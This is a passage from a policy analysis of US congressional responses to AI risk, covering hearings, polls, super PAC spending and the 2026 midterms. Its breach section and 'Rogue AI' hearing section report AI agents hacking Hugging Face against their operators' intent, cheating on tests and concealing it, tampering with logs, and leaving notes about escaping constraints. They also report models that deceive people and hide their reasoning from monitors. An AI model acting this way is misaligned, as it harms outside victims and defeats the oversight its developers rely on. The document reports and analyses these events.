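The lack of ready legislative text was probably the larger obstacle. By contrast, the European Commission had proposed an AI law in April 2021, so when ChatGPT appeared, European legislators could add rules for general-purpose models to a bill they were already negotiating. They passed it in 2024.

### Whether politicians or experts led the debate

Bruinsma and colleagues studied who was driving the debate in Sweden by searching leading newspapers for opinion articles that mentioned AI, published between January 2000 and October 2023. They found 318 and kept the 74 that were actually about AI. Three academics then classified each article by its author's affiliation and by whether its core argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk, or no risk.

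Academics wrote 31 of the articles, people in companies 15, politicians 14, and non-governmental organisations 10. Academics and companies wrote the other four together. Politicians wrote none of the 11 articles on long-term risk, and most of their articles did not argue about risk. The number of articles rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, especially those on short-term risks.

Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite was leading the debate while politicians were relatively silent. The claim about politicians is well supported, but it is harder to establish who led by counting authors, because a professor who publishes more articles than a minister may still be reacting to the minister. Finding out who led would require comparing the timing of expert, media and political attention, as Schiff tried to do with tweets. The sample is also small enough for individual authors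 to affect the results. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on long-term risk.

Earlier studies differ on who leads political debate. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a British study in which national media tended to lead, although media and politicians influenced each other, and Swedish work on computers and robotics in the 1980s and 1990s, when voters followed the parties' opinions. But American state legislators seem quite responsive to the public, so the Swedish result is weak evidence about Congress. The American events of 2023 still look similar in one respect, since people outside politics wrote both open letters.

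### The gap: January 2025 to July 2026

The 2024 election changed the politics stream. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. Three weeks later, Vice President J. D. Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and he warned other governments against excessive regulation. The problems that worried researchers in 2023 remained unsolved, but the new administration gave them lower priority.

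Congress still passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in spring 2025, and its passage fits Kingdon's account well. The problem had identifiable victims, senators had already worked on the bill's short text, and both parties and the first lady supported it.

California and New York then enacted transparency laws for frontier developers in the same year, though no sudden disaster had prompted them. California's law, SB 53, was a narrower successor to the bill Governor Newsom had vetoed in 2024. He commissioned an expert report between the veto and the new law. SB 53's history suggests that such a law can pass without a focusing event if specialists have had time to revise the proposal and officeholders are receptive.

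### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for developers to share. (An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to work through a task on its own.) OpenAI had been testing the agents' cybersecurity skills, but no one had told them to attack Hugging Face.

The fullest public account of the scale came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Its president, Chris Painter, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, he gave these figures:

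| Stage | Approximate number of agents |
|---|---|
| Launched for the test | 10,000 |
| Joined a shared message board | 1,200 |
| Took part in compromising Hugging Face | 700 |

About 7 percent of the agents took part, including well over half of those on the message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Painter said the agents had also found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to conceal it. He described the break-in as an offshoot of that more ambitious effort.

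The agents acted against their operators' intentions, and in that sense this was a loss of control. It is less clear whether OpenAI could readily have stopped them. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that Senator Josh Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless", partly because the company reportedly failed to take protective measures after discovering the problem.

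Other reports suggested that the breach may not have been an isolated incident. An OpenAI employee told *TIME* that related incidents had been happening internally for a while, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington policy institute. CNAS also cited a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, about escaping the company's constraints. It was unclear whether the notes were connected to the Hugging Face breach.

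The breach did little damage compared with a plane crash, but unlike the warnings of 2023, it involved an outside victim and a sequence of events that investigators could reconstruct. There was still no reliable count of such incidents, because developers do not have to report every one publicly. Senator Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, worried that policymakers did not know how many there had been. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) likewise stressed that policymakers need factual information about what AI systems have done.

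### Congress from July to the election

Calls for regulation began almost at once. By 22 July, one House member had called the breach "extremely alarming", according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026). The following week, Senator Maria Cantwell raised the breach at a hearing on telecommunications networks and said that federal experts and the national laboratories must lead the testing of frontier models, according to a Senate Commerce Committee release.

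Bills came more slowly. On 3 September Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency write guidance on securing AI agents. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) said that Washington had been slow to respond.

The next week, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with similar fears. LaCasse, citing the news site Semafor, reports that Coxon's resignation was the main reason for talks on a safety bill between Klobuchar, Thune (by then the Senate majority leader) and Ted Cruz. On 9 September, OpenAI emailed congressional offices, urging Congress to pass "foundational" safety legislation.

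Congress most likely responded to the breach and a resignation together, rather than to the breach alone. Its busiest period came seven weeks after the breach was disclosed, and the resignation seems to have set off the most important negotiation. Researchers had warned of extinction before, but legislators now had a recent example of agents escaping their operators' control. Solender reported that Hawley and his Democratic colleague Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do.

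Several proposals were already circulating. Hawley and Blumenthal had a bill on federal testing, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had one on kill switches, and Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had the FRONTIER Act. But none had enough support to pass, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Thune and Klobuchar's text was still not public in mid-September. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the negotiations and opposed a light-touch approach.

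Republicans were divided. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves, and that America would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Trump dismissed the fear of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax". Senator Thom Tillis disagreed that it was a hoax, but wanted industry to write the first rules. Several senators told Roll Call that their party's policy lunch on 15 September had not discussed AI regulation in any depth.

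The House was about to begin a six-week recess that would last until after the election. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged on 16 September that the chance to act before the midterms had essentially gone. Senator John Kennedy told them that passing a broader AI bill would be impossible before the election, and probably in the session after it too. Rand Paul's objection blocked Kennedy's own narrower request that day.

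Solender notes that Congress tends to find bipartisan agreement in crises, and mentions the 2022 gun safety law, which came only a month after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. Senate leaders had encouraged a small group to negotiate that law, and the president wanted to sign it. But in September 2026, the Speaker and the president both opposed new restrictions on AI.

These events fit Kingdon's account, but perhaps too easily. When the public is worried and the president is not, an observer can call the politics stream open or closed depending on what Congress did. The theory is more useful as a checklist than for predicting votes. California provides a slightly stricter test because its legislators faced the same national events. On 9 September, Newsom signed two bills on independent audits. Legislators had been working on one of them since 2025, and neither the governor nor the majority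 objected in principle. The breach may have helped, but California already had a bill text and willing leaders before it happened.

### What the polls show

Advocates of regulation often cite public opinion. Pollsters ask about the pace of AI in slightly different ways, so comparing their results can show how much the wording matters. The earliest figures here come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) asked similar questions in two polls a few weeks apart, and Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a poll of registered voters. The latest is AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October 2026.

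| Poll | What is moving | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | AI's advance | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, early May 2026 | AI's advance | 71% | – | 2% |
| YouGov, late May 2026 | AI's advance | 59–71%, depending on party | 22% | 1% |
| Fox News, registered voters | The use of AI | about 60% | about 30% | 6% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI's development | 64% | – | 8% |

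In every survey, a clear majority of both Republicans and Democrats said "too fast." The differences of a few points could come from the wording, the people surveyed or chance. The answer options also affect the results. Excluding the 16 percent of Pew's respondents who were not sure raises the share saying "too quickly" from 63 to 75 percent.

The polls don't show a jump in public concern after the Hugging Face breach. Pew's 63 percent in February and AP-NORC's 64 percent in October are nearly the same, although comparing different pollsters' results could hide a modest change. Even before the incidents, most people already thought AI was moving too fast. The main change over the summer was in how politicians and AI researchers behaved.

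Changing the subject of a poll question affects the answers much more than changing a verb. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). That figure includes both people who are terrified and people who think a remote possibility deserves some concern. In a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91 percent of respondents wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI.

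"Guardrails" could mean anything from a published safety plan to a ban, and a question that mentioned tradeoffs, such as higher costs or Chinese competition, would probably get less agreement. Most respondents also doubted those who might build the guardrails. In the Fox News poll, 63 percent of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and in the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

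People in both parties are therefore uneasy about AI, but these answers provide little evidence of which bill they want or whether they would change their vote over it.

### Campaign money

Two rival networks of super PACs focused on AI in 2026. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, as long as it does not coordinate with candidates or give them money directly.

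Leading the Future began in August 2025 with $100 million and the backing of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (Fortune, 2025). It favours light regulation and a single national rulebook. By April 2026 it and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Some of its money went to state politics, including a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida (WYSU, 2026).

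Public First supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. The company announced a $20 million gift to a related non-profit in February. Anthropic bars that non-profit from spending the company's donations on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for a New York City House seat in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge's analysis of election filings gives a somewhat lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

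After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge attributes this to the public's dislike of AI. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive November race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

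In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. The $250 million in headlines about the defeat also includes the cryptocurrency industry's money. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, calculated that the side backed by the two industries had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called.

Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those supported by the network that wants more regulation. The Democratic wave therefore explains much of the result, and the losses are not clear evidence that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. High win rates can also overstate a network's influence. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) shows that the main cryptocurrency network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones.

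Money can also influence legislators who never face an attack advertisement, if they vote differently for fear of one. Election results cannot measure this influence. The fear may now be weaker. Even Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, criticised AI super PACs in his campaign and won his June race for the state Senate.

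### A new majority with several AI problems

The midterms gave Democrats control of both chambers, which will let them schedule bills and issue subpoenas from January 2027. They plan to introduce many bills on AI systems and data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The summer's incidents remain part of the case for acting quickly. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) opens with the unauthorised cyberattacks and the fear that AI might evade human control.

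Yet much of the anger that helped Democrats was about data centres, not frontier safety. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to them with shaping key races. A law on data centres would not necessarily make the models trained in them safer. Party leaders have also promised a wide-ranging investigation of Nvidia and the Commerce Department (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). These subjects will compete with frontier safety for hearing days and staff.

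One proposed solution is a select committee, a temporary panel devoted to a single subject. Representatives Lieu and Bill Foster have pushed for one in the House, and a senator proposed one for the Senate in November, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Such a committee could keep AI safety on the agenda after memory of the Hugging Face breach fades. However, members of the committees that already oversee AI may be reluctant to share authority with it.

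## Who was heard in hearings and forums, and what came of it

When a committee holds a hearing on AI safety, the majority party picks most of the witnesses and the minority usually gets at least one. The three to five people chosen end up speaking for everyone with a stake in the subject.

Members can learn something from a hearing, though the format isn't good for learning. At the Senate Judiciary subcommittee's first AI hearing, in May 2023, each senator had only seven minutes for questions. Witnesses put their positions on the record, so others can hold them to those positions later. A chair can use a hearing to show companies and colleagues that a subject matters. Senators who run hearings together sometimes later write bills together, as Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley have done since 2023.

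But a hearing changes no law, and members have few ways of checking what witnesses tell them. A committee can subpoena people and documents, but it usually just invites witnesses, who can decline. A chair can also choose a panel to suit a conclusion. The witness lists of five prominent Senate hearings differ a great deal:

| Hearing | Witnesses from companies that build or supply AI | Other witnesses |
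|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023, "Rules for Artificial Intelligence" | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM) | Gary Marcus (New York University) |
| 25 July 2023, "Principles for Regulation" | Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley) |
| 12 September 2023, "Legislating on Artificial Intelligence" | Brad Smith (Microsoft), William Dally (Nvidia) | Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |
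| 8 May 2025, "Winning the AI Race" | Altman, Smith, Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave) | None |
| 30 September 2026, "Rogue AI" | None | Chris Painter (METR), Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research), Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project), Paul Ohm (Georgetown University), Kurt Gaudette (Dragos) |

Company witnesses took nine of the 18 seats, but they had all of them in May 2025 and none in September 2026. The chairs had different aims. Blumenthal, a Democrat, ran the first three hearings and wanted to write rules. Ted Cruz ran the fourth and wanted to remove them. Hawley ran the fifth and wanted to make companies pay for damage. (He did invite Altman, who declined.)

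### The three hearings of 2023

Blumenthal opened the May hearing with a recorded imitation of his own voice. Software trained on his speeches had produced the voice, and ChatGPT had written the words.

The three witnesses made different claims about safety. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and he proposed a licensing agency, which he later opposed. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had founded AI companies, warned of dangerous medical advice and persuasive lies on an enormous scale. He was also frightened by Auto-GPT, a free program that let a language model use the internet and write code with little supervision. Montgomery said that AI was a tool within human control, and that Congress should regulate particular uses of it rather than the underlying technology.

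Extinction came up only in passing. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier view that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear, and said he doubted it was unemployment. Altman then spoke in general terms about significant harm.

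Most of the questions were about more immediate dangers. Hawley asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use models to predict and steer voters. Amy Klobuchar's staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a Minnesota polling place, and the tweet it wrote gave voters a made-up address. Marsha Blackburn asked who would pay the country singer Garth Brooks for songs in his style. Lindsey Graham pressed Montgomery on whether the country needed a new agency, and she said she didn't think so.

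John Kennedy got the most concrete answers by asking each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. Marcus wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs before wide release, an agency able to recall products, and money for safety research. Montgomery wanted companies to disclose their training data and Congress to define the riskiest uses. Altman added independent audits, and tests of whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's control.

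Marcus was right to worry about agents. But OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, so a review before release might have come too late.

The July witnesses were more alarmed. Amodei said the models of the time could supply some of the steps needed to make a biological weapon, though unreliably. He extrapolated two or three years ahead and saw a substantial risk that models would fill in the rest, helping many more people carry out an attack. Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, said he now thought human-level AI might be as little as five years away. Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, proposed a kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself, conditions that closely match the Hugging Face breach.

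A dated forecast is unusually useful on the record because others can check it. In May 2025, less than two years after Amodei's testimony, Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that its newest model would give novices meaningful help with such weapons, and it tightened its safeguards. Anthropic was judging its own product and did not find that the model had filled in every missing step, but its assessment was close enough to the forecast that senators could not dismiss the forecast as invention.

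By the September hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley had published a one-page framework for a law, which included licensing by an independent body, liability for harm and transparency duties. Smith welcomed it and argued for emergency brakes on AI that controls infrastructure such as power grids. Dally said that uncontrollable general intelligence was science fiction, since people would always decide how much power to give a model. Hartzog, a law professor, called disclosure and ethics principles half measures and argued that lawmakers should also put firm limits on how companies design and use AI.

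The framework gave the two senators a common position, though Congress did not enact it. They later wrote a bill that would have the Department of Energy test advanced models. At the "Rogue AI" hearing three years later, Blumenthal was still asking colleagues to support the bill.

### "Winning the AI Race", May 2025

All four witnesses at Cruz's Commerce Committee hearing were senior executives. Participants treated safety mostly as a matter of staying ahead of China. Smith said the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. Senators asked about electricity, chip export rules and the burden of differing state laws. Altman said a single, light federal approach sounded good to him.

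Three days later, House Republicans published the text of a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Drafting had almost certainly begun before the hearing, but the hearing provided recent testimony in favour of one national standard, and no witness on the panel opposed it. Democratic senators could object in their questions, but without the authority of an independent expert. Cruz also promised a bill to let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules, and he introduced one that September.

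### "Rogue AI", September 2026

Hawley held his hearing in a homeland security subcommittee. The hearing's official page, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026), includes the witnesses' written testimony. According to Liu, Painter described the Hugging Face breach, including the agents' attempts to interfere with logs.

Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. He said researchers were already seeing models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. Senator Ruben Gallego asked him how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," he replied. Researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason in a mixture of English and something else that they could not fully follow. Such reasoning is a problem for the many developers who monitor a model by reading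 its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical solution yet. Developers could train a second model to translate, but he thought that would be brittle.

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. In his opening statement in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) put the chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. He feared that misaligned systems would be much harder to notice by then. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting good enough at hacking to cover their tracks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had apparently scored reasonably well on alignment tests.

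Gaudette, whose company protects industrial control systems, made the more modest claim that AI was making attacks faster and easier, though not necessarily inventing new kinds. In Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system had directed an attacker towards the network that runs a water utility and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed the default ones. He said many small American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks properly. Changing default passwords is a cheap partial remedy that doesn't require agreement about superintelligence.

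The witnesses asked for different things. Hobbhahn wanted "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers test a model throughout its development with the same access as employees. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Kokotajlo wanted outsiders to see incident logs and figures on how companies divide their computing power. He also wanted companies to use less of that power to automate research. Ohm, a law professor, talked mainly about liability. Gaudette asked for better sharing of information about attacks and a clear federal contact for utilities under attack.

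The senators' questions also varied. Democrats concentrated on mandatory standards, while most Republicans stressed competition with China. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about fraud, harm to children and incident reporting. Andy Kim said that voluntary commitments would not be enough. Hawley told the witnesses in 2026 that he was unsure whether AI would threaten humanity's survival but was deeply worried about cyberattacks, a concern similar to what they were describing. Blumenthal had also shifted the focus away from extinction in 2023, when he turned a question about it into one about jobs.

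The most direct legislative result was a bill that predated the hearing. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley had announced the day before that he would seek to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The hearing therefore mainly gave him an audience for the proposal and expert support for parts of it. His cosponsor was Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. Accounts differ on whether the bill had been introduced. Graham (2026) reported on 1 October, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, that the two had introduced it, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to.

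Because Altman was absent, senators could not ask him under oath what OpenAI knew and when. Senators from both parties had already sent the company separate demands for information, as ABC News reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The witnesses who did testify depended on OpenAI for access. Kokotajlo said the company had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises.

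OpenAI told Roll Call that it had received the invitation on the Friday before a Wednesday hearing, which is short notice for a chief executive. It also said it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. This was meant to show cooperation, and perhaps it did, but the meetings were private, so the public could not know which questions the company had answered.

### Leach's study of the Senate hearings

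In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach (2026) examined whether industry shapes what senators believe about AI. Leach analysed all 15 hours of the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. These were the three described above and three more, on journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders.

Leach used thematic analysis, a method for finding recurring ideas in text. She marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into broad themes, and wrote notes on the understandings of AI that participants seemed to share. She concluded that industry witnesses frequently invoked three of these understandings and that senators adopted them.

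The first is that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Altman told the May 2023 hearing that AI tools might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but admitted that existing tools could not. Leach argues that senators tended to drop this caveat. Blumenthal, for example, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach thinks such talk makes present harms seem acceptable for the sake of the benefits, while ignoring who gets the benefits and who bears the harms.

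The second is that AI is inevitable. Dally said the genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush and said he did not expect a pause, though he knew experts had asked for one. In Leach's view, this belief relieves legislators of the hard work of deciding whether to slow or redirect the technology.

Leach calls the third "AI nationalism", the view that American companies advance American values and that light-touch regulation is the American way. Rijul Gupta, whose company DeepMedia detects deepfakes, contrasted a market-driven American approach with a state-driven Chinese one and warned against copying China. Senator Chris Coons worried about Chinese AI that would reinforce Communist Party values, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens democracy and open markets.

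Leach also finds a contradiction. Industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable, yet so fragile that ordinary regulation might halt its progress. That is a fair criticism of some of the testimony. (A defender could answer that AI is unstoppable in the world as a whole but easy to drive out of one country, which is roughly what Dally seems to have meant.)

### How many witnesses came from industry

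Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry. Her figures need some care. The methods section gives 21 witnesses, but a later passage says that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen. The appendix lists 21 people, with a category for each, and gives these counts:

| Who counts as industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Those labelled only as technology industry | 8 | 38% |
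| Also those with a second label, such as academia | 11 | 52% |
| Also former industry staff | 13 | 62% |

None of these counts matches the text's figure of 10 of 16. That figure may be left over from an earlier draft, because the appendix gives 10 of 17 by the middle definition if the sixth hearing is excluded. "Overwhelmingly" is too strong by any of the three counts. The widest count also includes William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who came to criticise the company.

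The label "industry" also covers different interests. Three of the eight purely industry witnesses ran small companies and testified at the deepfakes hearing. At least two of them sold tools to detect fakes and might gain from rules requiring detection. Only Altman and Amodei ran frontier developers.

The appendix lists nobody from a trade union, a consumer group or a national civil rights organisation, and only one government official, New Hampshire's secretary of state. Such groups could still submit written material. For the May 2023 hearing, Blumenthal entered into the record a letter from a member of the Alphabet Workers Union and a report of more than 1,200 pages from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. Probably few senators read the report, while everyone in the room heard Altman testify.

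### What such coding can show about influence

Leach's quotations are good evidence that both company witnesses and senators talked in these three ways, but much weaker evidence that the senators got the ideas from the witnesses.

The order of events is a problem for Leach's claim that senators took up AI nationalism after industry had laid it out. Coons made his remark in May 2023, four months before the statement she quotes from Dally and eleven months before the one from Gupta. Booker also spoke of a genie before Dally did. In the transcript of the first hearing, Blumenthal mentioned the promise of curing cancer and Dick Durbin called AI's potential enormous before any witness had spoken.

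Companies may still have influenced the senators. Altman called American leadership critical before Coons made his remark at the same hearing. Blumenthal also thanked the witnesses for meeting senators privately beforehand, and companies could have shaped the senators' views in those meetings. Or senators and executives may both have picked up ideas that had circulated in American politics for decades. The transcripts are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

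The study also gives no counts of passages, so a reader can't tell whether the three themes filled most of the 15 hours or a small part of them. Leach's claim that present harms went largely unconsidered doesn't fit the May 2023 hearing very well, since senators spent much of it on fake election information, copyright, voice cloning and failing local newspapers. The claim fits better for environmental damage, which she stresses and which barely came up that day.

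Her critics' most obvious reply is that many witnesses argued against the industry's interests. Marcus told senators that the large companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us", and asked why anyone should. Bengio and Russell had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. Hartzog said the measures companies favoured would not be enough. The news executives at the fourth hearing wanted AI companies to pay for the articles they used.

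Leach could answer that even critics accepted the industry's premises. Her best example is Russell, who estimated the cash value of general AI at $14 quadrillion or more, about 220 times the value of the US stock market. But Russell was explaining why companies would be hard to stop. He called that sum a magnet pulling the field forward, then immediately cited Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines might be expected to take control. Sorting short passages by theme can easily misclassify a warning like Russell's as a promise.

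The industry's interest is also hard to identify. A licensing agency would have constrained OpenAI, but it might have hurt smaller rivals more, and IBM opposed one. A better test of influence would compare what senators said before and after meeting particular companies, or look for company language in bills. Leach has usefully shown which assumptions were common among those present, but their origin remains unclear.

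### The AI Insight Forums

While Blumenthal held public hearings, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, organised nine closed meetings for senators, called AI Insight Forums, between 13 September and 6 December 2023. He argued that ordinary hearings were too slow and theatrical for the subject, and that senators needed to learn quickly from people who disagreed with each other.

The guest list for the first forum included ten current or former heads of technology companies, among them Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, Altman and Jensen Huang. It also included the leaders of the country's main union federation, the teachers' and screenwriters' unions, and a coalition of civil rights groups. The guests represented a broader range of interests than the witnesses at any of the five hearings, though the executives got most of the attention. Schumer asked whether government should have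 a role in regulating AI, and said afterwards that every guest had raised a hand. They agreed only on that general point, as nobody had to say what the role should be.

Senators could not question the guests aloud. Elizabeth Warren complained that billionaires were lobbying Congress behind closed doors. Hawley refused to attend and asked why the Senate would invite the biggest monopolists to advise it and then shut out the public.

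The later forums were smaller and more specialised. The second, on innovation, had 21 guests, among them the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and John Doerr. Afterwards Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who helped organise the series, said AI development would need $56 billion over three years. The other forums dealt with jobs, high-risk uses, elections, privacy and liability, copyright and transparency, and national security.

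The eighth forum, on the last day of the series, was about catastrophic risk. Bengio and Russell attended again, along with Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wanted governments to build the capacity for an international halt. The skeptics were the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who thought fears of extinction were badly overblown, and Martin Casado of Andreessen's investment firm. Few public hearings had brought together such opposed views of the danger, and the forum may have been the better format for doing so, since a hearing panel of three or four leaves little room for disagreement among experts.

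### The roadmap and the shadow report

Schumer, Rounds and two colleagues published their conclusions in May 2024 as a "roadmap" for Senate committees. The roadmap contained no bill text, and its firmest recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-military AI research to at least $32 billion a year. On safety, it asked committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release. It also supported a national privacy law and further study of liability.

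A coalition of civil society groups that included the AI Now Institute replied with a shadow report. They argued that the forums had given industry too much weight, and that the roadmap promised companies public money while putting off rules on discrimination, workers' rights, privacy and concentrated power. They said detailed proposals already existed for many of the necessary policies, so more study was an excuse for delay.

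The document's budget figure was precise and its safety language vague, which supports the critics' complaint. But money is easier to agree on than regulation, and nine meetings of people with opposed views were likely to produce a document that committed senators to little, whoever was invited. The critics' claim that solutions were ready was stronger for privacy and discrimination, where bills had existed for years, than for frontier models.

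Schumer wanted the committees to turn the roadmap into bills, but Congress passed no law on frontier safety before Republicans took over the Senate in January 2025, so the forums failed by his own standard. They may have done more to educate members and staff, but nobody measured that.

### Candour and public accountability

Less formal meetings have continued. House members held a roundtable on AI in April 2026, and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators in September. Individual senators also meet executives on their own. Altman and Huang were due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, within days of the Hugging Face disclosure, according to *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026). Altman did not attend Hawley's public hearing two months later.

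There are good reasons for some privacy. An executive may describe a security flaw that attackers could use, or admit a failure that his lawyers would tell him not to mention on camera. A senator may ask a basic question without fear of looking foolish. Members of opposing parties can explore a compromise before their supporters hear about it.

It is less clear that people say more in private. Many guests at the Insight Forums published written statements, which resembled what they were already saying in public. The most revealing moments on record came from public exchanges, such as Marcus prompting Altman about his worst fear and Gallego questioning Hobbhahn.

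It is also hard to hold people to account for statements they made in private. Altman's reversal on government approval is public knowledge because he testified both times. If he had made his 2023 proposal only in Schumer's forum, critics would have had no transcript to quote. Closed sessions seem easiest to justify for details that would help an attacker, and hardest to justify for a company's views on how the government should regulate it.

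Who gets invited matters in both hearings and forums. In June 2026 a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity with witnesses from Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026). Such witnesses know a lot about attacks and defences, but they are unlikely to dwell on their own companies' failures, and publishing a transcript doesn't fix that if nobody on the panel disagrees with them.

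### An open consultation

Some consultations are open to anyone. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, asked the public how to make AI systems accountable and received more than 1,440 comments. About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves, and about 175 from organisations or people writing on their behalf. Industry and its trade associations accounted for roughly 48 percent of this second group, advocacy non-profits for 37 percent, and academic and research bodies for 15 percent.

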